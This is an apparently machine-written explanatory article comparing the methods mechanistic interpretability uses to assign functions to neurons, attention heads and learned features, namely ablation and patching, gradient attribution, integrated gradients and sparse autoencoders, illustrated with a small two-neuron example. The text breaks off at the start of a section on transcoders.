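# How neurons and attention heads are assigned functions: gradient attribution, dictionary learning, matrix factorisation and reverse engineering compared

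## What does it mean to say that a neuron or an attention head has a function?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it. Training sets its billions of weights automatically, so no engineer decides what any part is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Researchers in the field assign functions to individual units, writing, for instance, that a neuron "detects Texas" or that an attention head "copies the previous token". A unit may also be a direction in the space of activations or a piece of a weight matrix.

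Most claims about what a neuron or attention head does come from four families of methods. Gradient attribution scores a unit by multiplying its activation (the number it produces on a given input) by how fast a chosen output changes as the activation changes. Dictionary learning trains an auxiliary model to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned set, and assigns functions to those directions. Matrix factorisation splits a matrix of recorded activations or weights into simpler pieces and interprets the pieces. Reverse engineering reconstructs the algorithm that the weights carry out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this aim to recovering source code from a compiled program.

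These methods can disagree about the same unit, partly because "function" has more than one meaning.

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, and each block adds its result to the vector it received. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. If r(i) is the stream after layer i, and a(i) and m(i) are the outputs of that layer's attention and MLP blocks, then

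r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i).

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix W_U converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Since the final stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum. Setting aside a normalisation step that rescales the stream, every head and every MLP block adds its own amount to the logit of "Paris". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this decomposition term by term.

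An MLP block reads the stream x through one matrix, applies a nonlinear function g to each of the resulting numbers, and writes back through a second matrix. A neuron is one of those numbers after the nonlinearity:

n_u = g(x · w_in,u), and MLP(x) = Σ_u n_u w_out,u.

Neuron u therefore has one direction that it reads and one fixed vector that it writes, scaled by its activation. In older models g is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a smooth relative of it. Many recent models, Meta's Llama 3 among them, use a gated design known as SwiGLU:

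n_u = SiLU(x · w_gate,u) × (x · w_up,u), with SiLU(z) = z·σ(z),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A SwiGLU neuron reads two directions, and its activation can be large with either sign. The same neuron can then raise a token's logit on some inputs and lower it on others, which complicates any one-line description of it.

An attention head moves information between token positions. At position i it assigns a weight a_ij to each position j up to and including i, and adds to the stream

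Σ_j a_ij W_O W_V x_j, with a_ij = softmax over j of (x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j / √d),

where d is the length of the head's internal vectors. The product W_Qᵀ W_K is the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The product W_O W_V is the OV circuit, which determines what it moves from there. The two are separate, and the separation leaves traces in behaviour. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues point out, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because no single matrix in it sees all three words together.

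Neurons outnumber attention heads. The five models that Li and Subramani studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) have between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

### Trigger, output and causal role

A neuron's trigger is whatever makes it active, its output is what it writes to the residual stream, and its causal role is what changes in the model's behaviour when someone alters the neuron. A claim about one can be true while the matching claim about another is false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

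A small invented network makes the difference concrete. Three concepts A, B and C occur one at a time and equally often, each with the value 1 when present and 0 when absent. Two neurons read them and one output combines the neurons:

h1 = ReLU(A + B), h2 = ReLU(A + C), y = 2·ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1.5).

| Input | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The network as a whole detects A, although neither neuron does so alone.

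Evidence about triggers comes from correlation with inputs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats an input-based explanation as an approximation to the function that takes an input to the unit's activation, and notes that most published explanations are of this kind. A common test shows people the inputs that activate a neuron most and asks whether a description fits them. This test is weak because it can't detect a description that is too broad. For example, if a neuron that responds to pets is run on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the label "animal" fits every activating picture and scores as well as the correct label "pet". Of the 18 evaluation metrics the paper examines, only five, including ordinary correlation, pass two basic checks against descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. Correlation still leaves an ambiguity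 in the two-neuron example, where h1 has a correlation of 0.5 with A, 0.5 with B and −1 with C. "A or B" and "anything except C" both fit these data perfectly, and only an input from outside the dataset, such as one with no concept present, could separate them.

A researcher can learn what a unit writes by reading the weights. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by W_U gives the tokens whose logits it directly raises or lowers, without running the model on any text. The weights show that h1 raises the sum inside y, exactly as h2 does. They also show why this does not change y on B, but only when the researcher reads the threshold of 1.5 and the other neuron as well. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tested descriptions of units against both their inputs and their outputs, and descriptions that drew on both did best on both tests.

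Finding a component's causal role requires intervening on it, because its direct contribution to the right token's logit may not predict how far that logit falls when the component is removed. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts. It compared each layer's direct effect (the change in the logit when every other component keeps its original value) with its total effect (the change when later layers are allowed to respond). The two differed in most layers, and the direct effect was often larger. After an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer contributed more, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the leading token's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A small ablation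 effect is therefore poor evidence that a component did nothing in the intact network.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

There is a mathematical reason to look at single neurons. In a purely linear network, xW₁W₂, one can rotate the intermediate vector by any orthogonal matrix O and undo the rotation in the next step without changing the output, since xW₁W₂ = (xW₁O)(O⁻¹W₂). The individual coordinates of the intermediate vector therefore carry no special meaning. A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom and makes the coordinates a privileged basis, one whose axes the architecture singles out, which can encourage features to line up with them. The residual stream has no such basis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) needed about 100 times fewer neurons than coordinates of the MLP blocks'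 outputs to account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and they think this difference in basis explains the result.

A privileged basis encourages neurons to be meaningful, but does not guarantee that each has only one meaning. A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes as almost orthogonal. The overlap causes interference, but overlapping concepts seldom occur together if each is rare. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) stresses the distinction between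 superposition, a proposed way of storing concepts, and polysemanticity, an observed pattern of responses that superposition may help to cause. In the small networks trained in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), polysemantic neurons appear alongside cleanly interpretable ones.

The two-neuron example has both properties. On the plane with axes h1 and h2, A lies at (1, 1), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 1), so three concepts share two dimensions and each neuron responds to two of them. If B and C occurred together, both neurons would be active and y would equal 1, wrongly indicating A. This error doesn't arise because the concepts occur one at a time. Researchers still dispute how polysemantic the neurons of real language models are, and dictionary learning began largely as an attempt to find better units than neurons.

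### Interventions and how to score them

Ablation replaces a unit's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input. M(x; h ← v) denotes the model's output on input x with unit h set to v. Zero ablation uses v = 0, and mean ablation uses the average of h over a dataset. Resample ablation uses v = h(x′) for an input x′ drawn at random. Activation patching also uses h(x′), but the researcher chooses an x′ that differs from x in one specific respect. The four methods give the following results for h1 on input A.

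| Intervention on h1 | Value given to h1 | y on A | Fall in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean ablation | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Resample ablation (average) | 1 or 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Patching from B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Patching from C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The neuron, input and output are the same in every row, but h1 accounts for all, two thirds, one third or none of the response to A, depending on the intervention.

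Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of ablation. It deletes information about the input, and it may also "spoof" the rest of the network by inserting false information. Mean ablation of h1 has the second effect on input C, where y rises from 0 to 1/3 although nothing related to A is present. To limit spoofing, they choose the constant that keeps the ablated model closest to the original on average. If closeness is measured by squared error, that constant for h1 is 3/4, and y on A falls by 1/2. They tested the method on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, using sentences in which the model must work out who receives an object. For the median head or MLP block, the resulting loss was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. By that reckoning, spoofing accounts for most of the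 loss under the older methods. The choice of ablation method sometimes matters less. When *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads important for mathematics from Llama-3.1-8B, performance on the GSM8K set of school problems fell by 40.6 under zero ablation and 36.3 under mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between samples.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer patching in most situations because the choice of the two prompts controls what the experiment tests. Swapping activations between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" identifies the units that process the landmark, but not those that only detect that the text is in English. Patching can run in two directions. Noising puts an activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean one, and tests whether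 the unit is necessary. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, and tests whether the unit is sufficient. In the two-neuron example, copying h1 from A into a run on C restores y to 1, since h2 is already active there. Copying it into a run on B changes nothing, because h1 is already active. In a run with no concept present, restoring either neuron alone does not restore y, because y requires both.

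The result of an ablation also depends on where it acts. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found existing code that zeroed a slice of the attention block's output after the block's final matrix had mixed all the heads. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects it gave for the 144 heads were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct ablation (r = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. With the correct ablation, removing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, against 0.029 for randomly chosen heads. But the evidence that these heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078) and became weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274). Huang therefore ranks showing an intervention effect above showing a correlation, but below both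 showing a contribution specific to one task and explaining the mechanism. Li and Subramani had the same difficulty with larger sets of heads and MLP blocks. Removing the set found for a task lowered performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the sets found for other tasks, or 5.4 points more when a different attribution method chose the sets.

Any of these experiments needs a number to record the change, and a common choice is the logit difference between a right answer r and a wrong answer r′:

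LD = logit(r) − logit(r′).

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) defines the effect of a denoising patch as LD in the patched run minus LD in the corrupted run. Probabilities, unlike logits, do not add up across components. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that a unit that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other units have contributed. They also warn that a patch that simply damages the model can produce a false positive. A corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so the damage can lower the logit of r′ and look like a recovery of r.

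For a whole circuit C, a small set of units said to carry out one behaviour, Arora and colleagues use two scores. Let m(S) be the average of a metric such as the logit difference when only the units in S keep their normal activations and every other unit takes its mean. With M for the full set of units and ∅ for none,

Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

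A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so a lower completeness score is better. Suppose the proposed circuit for detecting A is h1 alone, and the metric is y on input A. Under mean ablation, h1 scores 1/3 on both. Under zero ablation, it scores 0 on both. That is the ideal completeness score, because y vanishes without h1, but the worst faithfulness score, because h1 cannot produce y by itself. The circuit containing both h1 and h2 scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness under either ablation.

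## How does gradient attribution decide which units matter?

Ablation and patching test one unit at a time, and each test needs its own run of the model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion candidates to test in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, where each candidate is one neuron at one token position. Gradient attribution estimates the effects of all the candidates together, using the backward pass. This is a single sweep from output to input that computes how fast an output changes with each number inside the network. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights.

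### The first-order approximation

Let m be a number computed from the output, such as a logit difference. Suppose that a researcher changes one unit's activation from h to h′ and leaves the rest of the input alone. For a small change,

m(h′) − m(h) ≈ (h′ − h) × ∂m/∂h,

where ∂m/∂h is the slope at the original activation h. The formula replaces the curve relating m to h with its tangent and drops the later terms of the Taylor series. One backward pass supplies the slope for every unit, so scoring a unit costs one further multiplication.

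When h′ is zero, the estimated fall in m under zero ablation is h × ∂m/∂h, or gradient times activation. An attention head's output is a vector, so the product becomes a dot product, which equals the rate at which m changes as the head's whole output is scaled up or down. Kramár and colleagues note that researchers used similar formulas to prune networks before such scores were used in interpretability, for example in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019). Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2022, takes h′ from a second prompt and so approximates activation patching. It needs one forward pass for each of the two prompts and one backward pass.

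In the two-neuron example, y = 2(h1 + h2 − 1.5) on input A, where both neurons equal 1. The slope with respect to h1 is 2, so gradient times activation gives h1 a score of 2. Zero ablation lowers y by only 1. Following the tangent to h1 = 0 would take y from 1 to −1, but the ReLU stops y at 0 once h1 has dropped to 0.5.

The opposite error is more troublesome. On input C, h1 is 0 and h2 is 1, so their sum is below the threshold and the slope is 0. Attribution patching therefore predicts that copying h1 from A into the run on C will change nothing, but it actually raises y from 0 to 1.

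### Saturation

This second error comes from saturation, where a function is flat at the original activation but not at the new one. Attention weights are especially prone to it. When only one key changes, the softmax reduces to the logistic function of a single score z. If z is 7, the weight on that key is 0.999 and the slope is about 0.0009. Lowering z to 0 cuts the weight to 0.5, but the tangent predicts a fall of only 0.006, which is almost 80 times too small.

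Kramár and colleagues correct this by computing the softmax exactly and using gradients only for the steps after it. They combine the patched query or key with the other activations from the original run, compute the new attention weights, and multiply the change in those weights by the slope of m with respect to them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. On a prompt about cities and countries in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, many of the important attention units that plain attribution patching missed were queries and keys with large changes in attention, and the correction recovered most of them.

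Missing an important unit is a worse error than giving an unimportant one a high score. Researchers can patch the highest-scoring units one by one and discard those with no real effect, but they don't individually test units with low scores. To check for missed units, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining units and calculate a statistical upper limit on the largest effect any of them could have.

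### Edges, and direct against total effects

The same approximation can also score edges, the connections between units. Because the residual stream is a sum, a later unit's input is a sum of earlier outputs. The score of the edge from u to v is the change in u's output multiplied by the slope of m with respect to v's input alone. Patching edges exactly would take many more runs than patching units, but the gradient version reuses the passes already made.

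By the chain rule, the scores of all the edges leaving a unit add up to the unit's own score. One of these edges goes directly to the final logits and gives the unit's direct effect. The others pass through later units and give its indirect effect. An ordinary gradient score therefore estimates the total effect. Calculating the direct effect of every unit takes little compute, but Kramár and colleagues point out that this measure misses units that contribute only through other units. For example, a neuron at any position before the last has no direct effect on the next-token prediction.

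Gradient attribution can also miss a unit because it adds the unit's direct and indirect effects, which may nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron's direct effect is 10 and its indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value. Self-repair, which McGrath and colleagues measured, produces opposing effects of this kind because later layers compensate for a missing one.

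Kramár and colleagues reduce cancellation between opposing paths with a method called GradDrop. They repeat the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting scores. Opposing paths then no longer cancel in every pass. Of the three most badly missed neurons that GradDrop recovered, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have occurred between indirect paths. GradDrop helps less when researchers average scores over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on the next. Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching for neurons scored over a set of prompts.

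### Integrated gradients and conductance

A slope at one point can mislead, so integrated gradients averages slopes along a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in 2017 for a network's inputs. Applied to a layer of units, it starts from baseline activations h⁰, moves every unit in a straight line to its actual value, and gives unit u the score

IG_u = (h_u − h⁰_u) × ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂h_u dα,

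with the slope evaluated at h⁰ + α(h − h⁰). Adding the scores of all units gives the integral of the total rate of change of m along the path, which is m(h) − m(h⁰). This property is called completeness, a different use of the word from the circuit score of the same name.

In the two-neuron example with a baseline of zero, both neurons equal α along the path. Their sum, 2α, exceeds 1.5 only in the last quarter of the path, where the output's slope with respect to each neuron is 2, so each neuron scores 2 × ¼ = 0.5. The scores sum to 1, the value of y. Gradient times activation gives a sum of 4, because near A the output is 2h1 + 2h2 − 3 and the scores leave out the −3. Zero ablation gives a sum of 2, because removing either neuron reduces the output from 1 to 0 and the method counts that loss twice.

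| Method, on input A | h1 | h2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Zero ablation, one neuron at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from input B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from input C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows show that h1's credit depends on the baseline. It receives no credit with baseline B, because its activation is the same at both ends of the path, and all of the credit with baseline C.

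The attribution also depends on the path. If h1 alone moves from 0 to 1 while h2 stays at 1, the integral for h1 is exactly the effect of ablating it, which is 1. If both neurons move together, each receives 0.5. Researchers also have to approximate the integral with a finite number of steps. Ten equally spaced steps ending at the actual activations give each neuron 0.6 instead of 0.5, because three of the ten points lie above the threshold.

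When the path runs through the inputs instead of the activations, a hidden unit may not change at a steady rate. Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan proposed in 2019, handles this by multiplying the unit's change at each step by the slope at that step and adding the products. A common shortcut multiplies the unit's total change by its average slope. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (*Matryoshka Attribution*, 2026) call the shortcut technically incorrect, but found that the two versions agreed strongly on their language-model tasks.

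### Curvature in the rest of the network

A cheaper alternative to a full path keeps the next term of the Taylor series. For a change δ in a unit's activation, the error of attribution patching is

½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of m with respect to that activation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared this curvature, which includes everything downstream, with the curvature of a neuron's own nonlinearity. The downstream version was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting scores with the local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

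Computing δᵀHδ takes one extra backward pass per unit. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the patch into several steps and correct each one. They measured the error on the five units with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the table, "names" is the task of working out who receives an object.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction, one step | Correction, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
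|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | too costly |

The correction works well for names, except on Pythia-410M, where the patch is so large that a single step overshoots. The results for facts are harder to explain. Zhang and Wang integrate one head at a time, which should give the exact patching effect with enough steps, but on Gemma-2-2B both refinements level off near an error of 40%. Their agreement suggests that curvature along the path is not the main source of error on that task.

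A correction that is large relative to the original score also signals that the score may be wrong. In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4, which responds to repeated tokens, ranks 7th by activation patching on the names task but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. For this head the correction is 1.32 times the original score, far above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang suggest, and applying it moves the head up to 12th. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the scores that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the scores it flagged were that wrong.

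The method also assumes smooth functions. In the two-neuron example, the output is linear on either side of its threshold, so H is zero on input A and the score for h1 stays at 2.

### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the single backward pass but changes its rules. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes the new rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes an output's value back through a network and tries to keep the total constant from layer to layer. The forward pass is unchanged, but the backward pass treats certain quantities as constants, so no gradient flows through them.

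| Operation | Change to the backward pass | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Freeze the number that rescales the stream | Credit collapses towards zero |
| Attention | Freeze the attention weights | Values and weights both depend on the input |
| SiLU, z·σ(z) | Freeze σ(z) | The curve's slope differs from its average height |
| Multiplication of two signals | Halve the gradient | Both factors receive full credit |

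The normalisation is frozen because doubling the whole stream would otherwise leave the normalised stream unchanged, so m would have no slope in that direction. Without freezing, multiplying each coordinate of the stream by its gradient and adding the products therefore gives zero, however much the stream contributes. With the rescaling factor frozen, normalisation only multiplies the stream by a constant, which leaves the attribution unchanged.

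A single SwiGLU neuron illustrates the other two changes. Suppose it reads z = 2 through its gate and 3 through its other direction. Since σ(2) is 0.881, its activation is 2 × 0.881 × 3 = 5.28. Ordinary gradients give the gate a score of 6.54 and the other direction 5.28, for a total of 11.83, more than twice the activation. Freezing σ(2) lowers the gate's score to 5.28. Halving both scores then gives 2.64 each, which add up to the activation.

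Like attribution patching, RelP scores a unit by multiplying its change in activation by a coefficient, but RelP takes the coefficient from the modified backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the names task, in eight models. For the outputs of MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. RelP's scores miss a unit's influence on where later heads attend, because its rules freeze the attention weights.

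RelP also takes little compute. Arora and colleagues applied it to single neurons in their study of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They obtained better circuits than with integrated gradients in almost all settings, using one backward pass instead of ten. They used the modified network only to choose the neurons, and tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

A method that finds circuits well may still score single units inaccurately. GIM, a related method designed to find faithful circuits, softens the attention softmax during the backward pass to counter saturation. Zhang and Wang found that it estimated the effects of individual units less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

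The changed rules make no difference to the two-neuron example. A ReLU multiplies its input by a switch that is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and freezing the switch doesn't change the slope. RelP gives h1 a score of 2, and the total of the scores still differs from the output because of the constant −3.

### Learning an ordering by masking

Matryoshka attribution learns each unit's score through training instead of calculating it with a formula. Arora and colleagues start every unit's score s_u at zero and repeat the following steps on pairs of prompts that call for different answers.

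1. Draw a budget k at random, between 1 and one less than the number of units.
2. Give each unit a mask σ(s_u + c), choosing the constant c so that the masks add up to k.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, mixing each unit's computed value with its value on the other prompt. A mask of 1 keeps the computed value and a mask of 0 replaces it entirely.
4. Measure how well the model still gives the original answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

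Raising the budget raises every mask value, so the units kept at a small budget are also kept at a larger one. Training on all budgets at once therefore gives a single ranking of units, from which a researcher can take a circuit of any size. Earlier mask-learning methods targeted one circuit size per training run, and repeating the training for many sizes took about 50 times as much computation. The method has the top score on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up, although integrated gradients matches or slightly beats it for some kinds of unit on a measure that rewards small circuits.

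Arora and colleagues also prove that the first training step is close to integrated gradients. Let G_u(t) be the slope of m with respect to unit u's mask when every mask equals t. With all scores at zero, a budget of k out of N units sets every mask to t = k/N, where the logistic function has slope t(1 − t). The constant c keeps the masks at a fixed total, so one unit can gain only at the expense of others, and the update compares each unit with the average:

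change in s_u ∝ t(1 − t) × (G_u(t) − average of G(t) over all units).

Averaging over random budgets turns this into an integral over t from 0 to 1. The result is integrated gradients with the average subtracted and the middle of the path weighted most heavily, up to an error that shrinks as 1/N. A different distribution of budgets makes the weighting uniform. The proof assumes plain gradient descent. With the Adam optimiser and a very small stabilising constant, the first step depends on how often a unit's slope exceeds the average along the path, not by how much.

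After the first step the masks differ from unit to unit, so each unit's slope depends on which others are kept. This lets the method learn from combinations that a fixed path never includes. In the two-neuron example, though, the only possible budget is 1, so both masks are one half. If the replacement values are zero, the neurons sum to 1, which is below the threshold, so the slope is zero and the scores never change. The resulting tie is correct, but an ordering can't show that the two neurons matter only together.

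### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit on any attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method based on sharing credit among players in a game.

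The theorem concerns questions about small changes, such as whether raising an input slightly would raise the output. A person sees only the attribution scores and must choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the actual input. Let specificity be the worst-case probability of accepting the first description when it is true, and sensitivity the worst-case probability of rejecting it when the second is true. For any complete and linear method,

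specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Guessing at random, without looking at the model, already achieves equality.

An example with a single input, a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1, shows why. Completeness requires the score to equal f(1) − f(0), whatever the model does in between. Suppose one model is the straight line f(x) = x, and another rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both receive a score of 1, yet increasing the input slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The proof generalises this construction to show that, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. It requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood where that behaviour is specified, and a class of models that can bend as needed, such as ReLU networks.

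The plain gradient distinguishes the two models, whose slopes are 1 and −2, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it works for small enough changes. In their experiments on trained networks, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

The theorem also applies to hidden units if their activations are treated as inputs, but it does not establish whether integrated gradients can predict the effect of an ablation. Ablation sets a unit to a baseline value, and the theorem covers only a neighbourhood that excludes the baseline. The scores can also differ from ablation effects because integrated gradients divides a joint effect between neurons, as in the two-neuron example.

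Arora and colleagues reply that the theorem does not apply to Matryoshka attribution because the method is neither complete nor linear. It is not complete because adding the same constant to every score leaves the masks unchanged, so the scores need not sum to any particular value. It is not linear because a unit trained alone always has a mask equal to the budget, and its score stays at zero. This argument is correct but shows little, since subtracting the average from integrated gradients also breaks completeness without adding any information about the model.

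They also argue, more substantively in their view, that Bilodeau and colleagues themselves called for methods that optimise directly for the task at hand. Matryoshka attribution does this when the task is to find units that preserve an answer while others are replaced. But it was not trained to predict how the output responds to a small change in one unit, and falling outside the theorem's assumptions does not show that it can predict this.

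### What a score leaves open

Every score in this family depends on the chosen output and replacement value. If the two-neuron network had a second output, h1 − h2, gradient times activation on input A would give h1 a score of 1 and h2 a score of −1 for that output, although neither neuron had changed. On input B, h1 is active but scores 0 for y, because the slope there is zero. Calling a neuron a "knowledge neuron" because it scores highly when a model recalls a fact therefore adds an interpretation to the score. Gradient times activation, zero ablation and integrated gradients from zero each give h1 and h2 equal scores on input A, but those scores don't show that h1 also responds to B and h2 to C.

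## What does dictionary learning assign functions to?

Dictionary learning assigns functions to learned directions, called features, which replace the neurons and heads that gradient attribution scores. A claim such as "this feature detects Arabic script" is therefore about a direction that usually involves many neurons. The claim can be wrong because the label doesn't fit the direction, or because the network doesn't use the direction.

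The superposition hypothesis gives a reason to look for such directions. If a network uses superposition, each activation vector should be a sum of a few of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that finding these directions is then an older mathematical problem, sparse dictionary learning.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they also tried, at Anthropic, to train networks whose neurons each respond to only one concept, but gave up. They explain the failure with an example in which a single neuron is either on or off. Four concepts occur equally often, one at a time, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for one concept only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours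 the polysemantic neuron, even though no directions overlap.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which computes how active each feature is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the original vector from the active features. For an activation vector x, such as the activations of all the neurons in an MLP block,

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · (x − b) + c_i)

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i.

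Here e_i is the direction that feature i reads, c_i sets its threshold, d_i is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction x̂, and b is a fixed offset. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, keeps most features at zero, and λ sets its weight. Each d_i has length 1, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

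Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They preferred SAEs to stronger dictionary learning algorithms partly because SAEs can handle this much data. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder has much the same form as an MLP layer, so the two should have a similar ability to extract features.

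In the two-neuron example, A produces the activations (1, 1), B produces (1, 0) and C produces (0, 1). If the offset is zero and the dictionary has one direction of length 1 along each of these vectors, it can code A exactly in two ways.

| Code for A | Activations | L1 penalty, with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One feature along (1, 1) | √2 | 1.41 |
| The features for B and C together | 1 and 1 | 2 |

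The penalty favours the first code, and a simple encoder can produce it:

f_A = √2·ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1), f_B = ReLU(h1 − h2), f_C = ReLU(h2 − h1).

A now has its own feature, although no neuron is dedicated to it. With the offset at zero, no other dictionary could reconstruct the three vectors exactly at a lower penalty, because the activations that code a vector always sum to at least the vector's length.

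This outcome depends on the researcher's choices. If the dictionary has room for only two features, the exact solution with the lowest sparsity penalty uses the two neurons as its features, and A has no feature. Training can also reach a lower penalty if the offset is learned. With b = (1, 1), A incurs no penalty and needs no feature, and B and C each incur a penalty of 1. That solution is less likely in a real network, where most concepts are absent from most inputs and no single concept makes a good default.

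The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations it doesn't set to zero. For input A, the activation that minimises (√2 − f)² + λf is √2 − λ/2 instead of √2. With λ = 0.2, the reconstruction of A is (0.93, 0.93) instead of (1, 1), and the output y falls from 1 to 0.72. To address this, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues separate the decision about which features are active from the estimate of how active they are, and apply the penalty only to the decision. Another common design, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations on each input.

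### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder has the same form and a different target. It reads the input to an MLP block and learns to produce the block's output:

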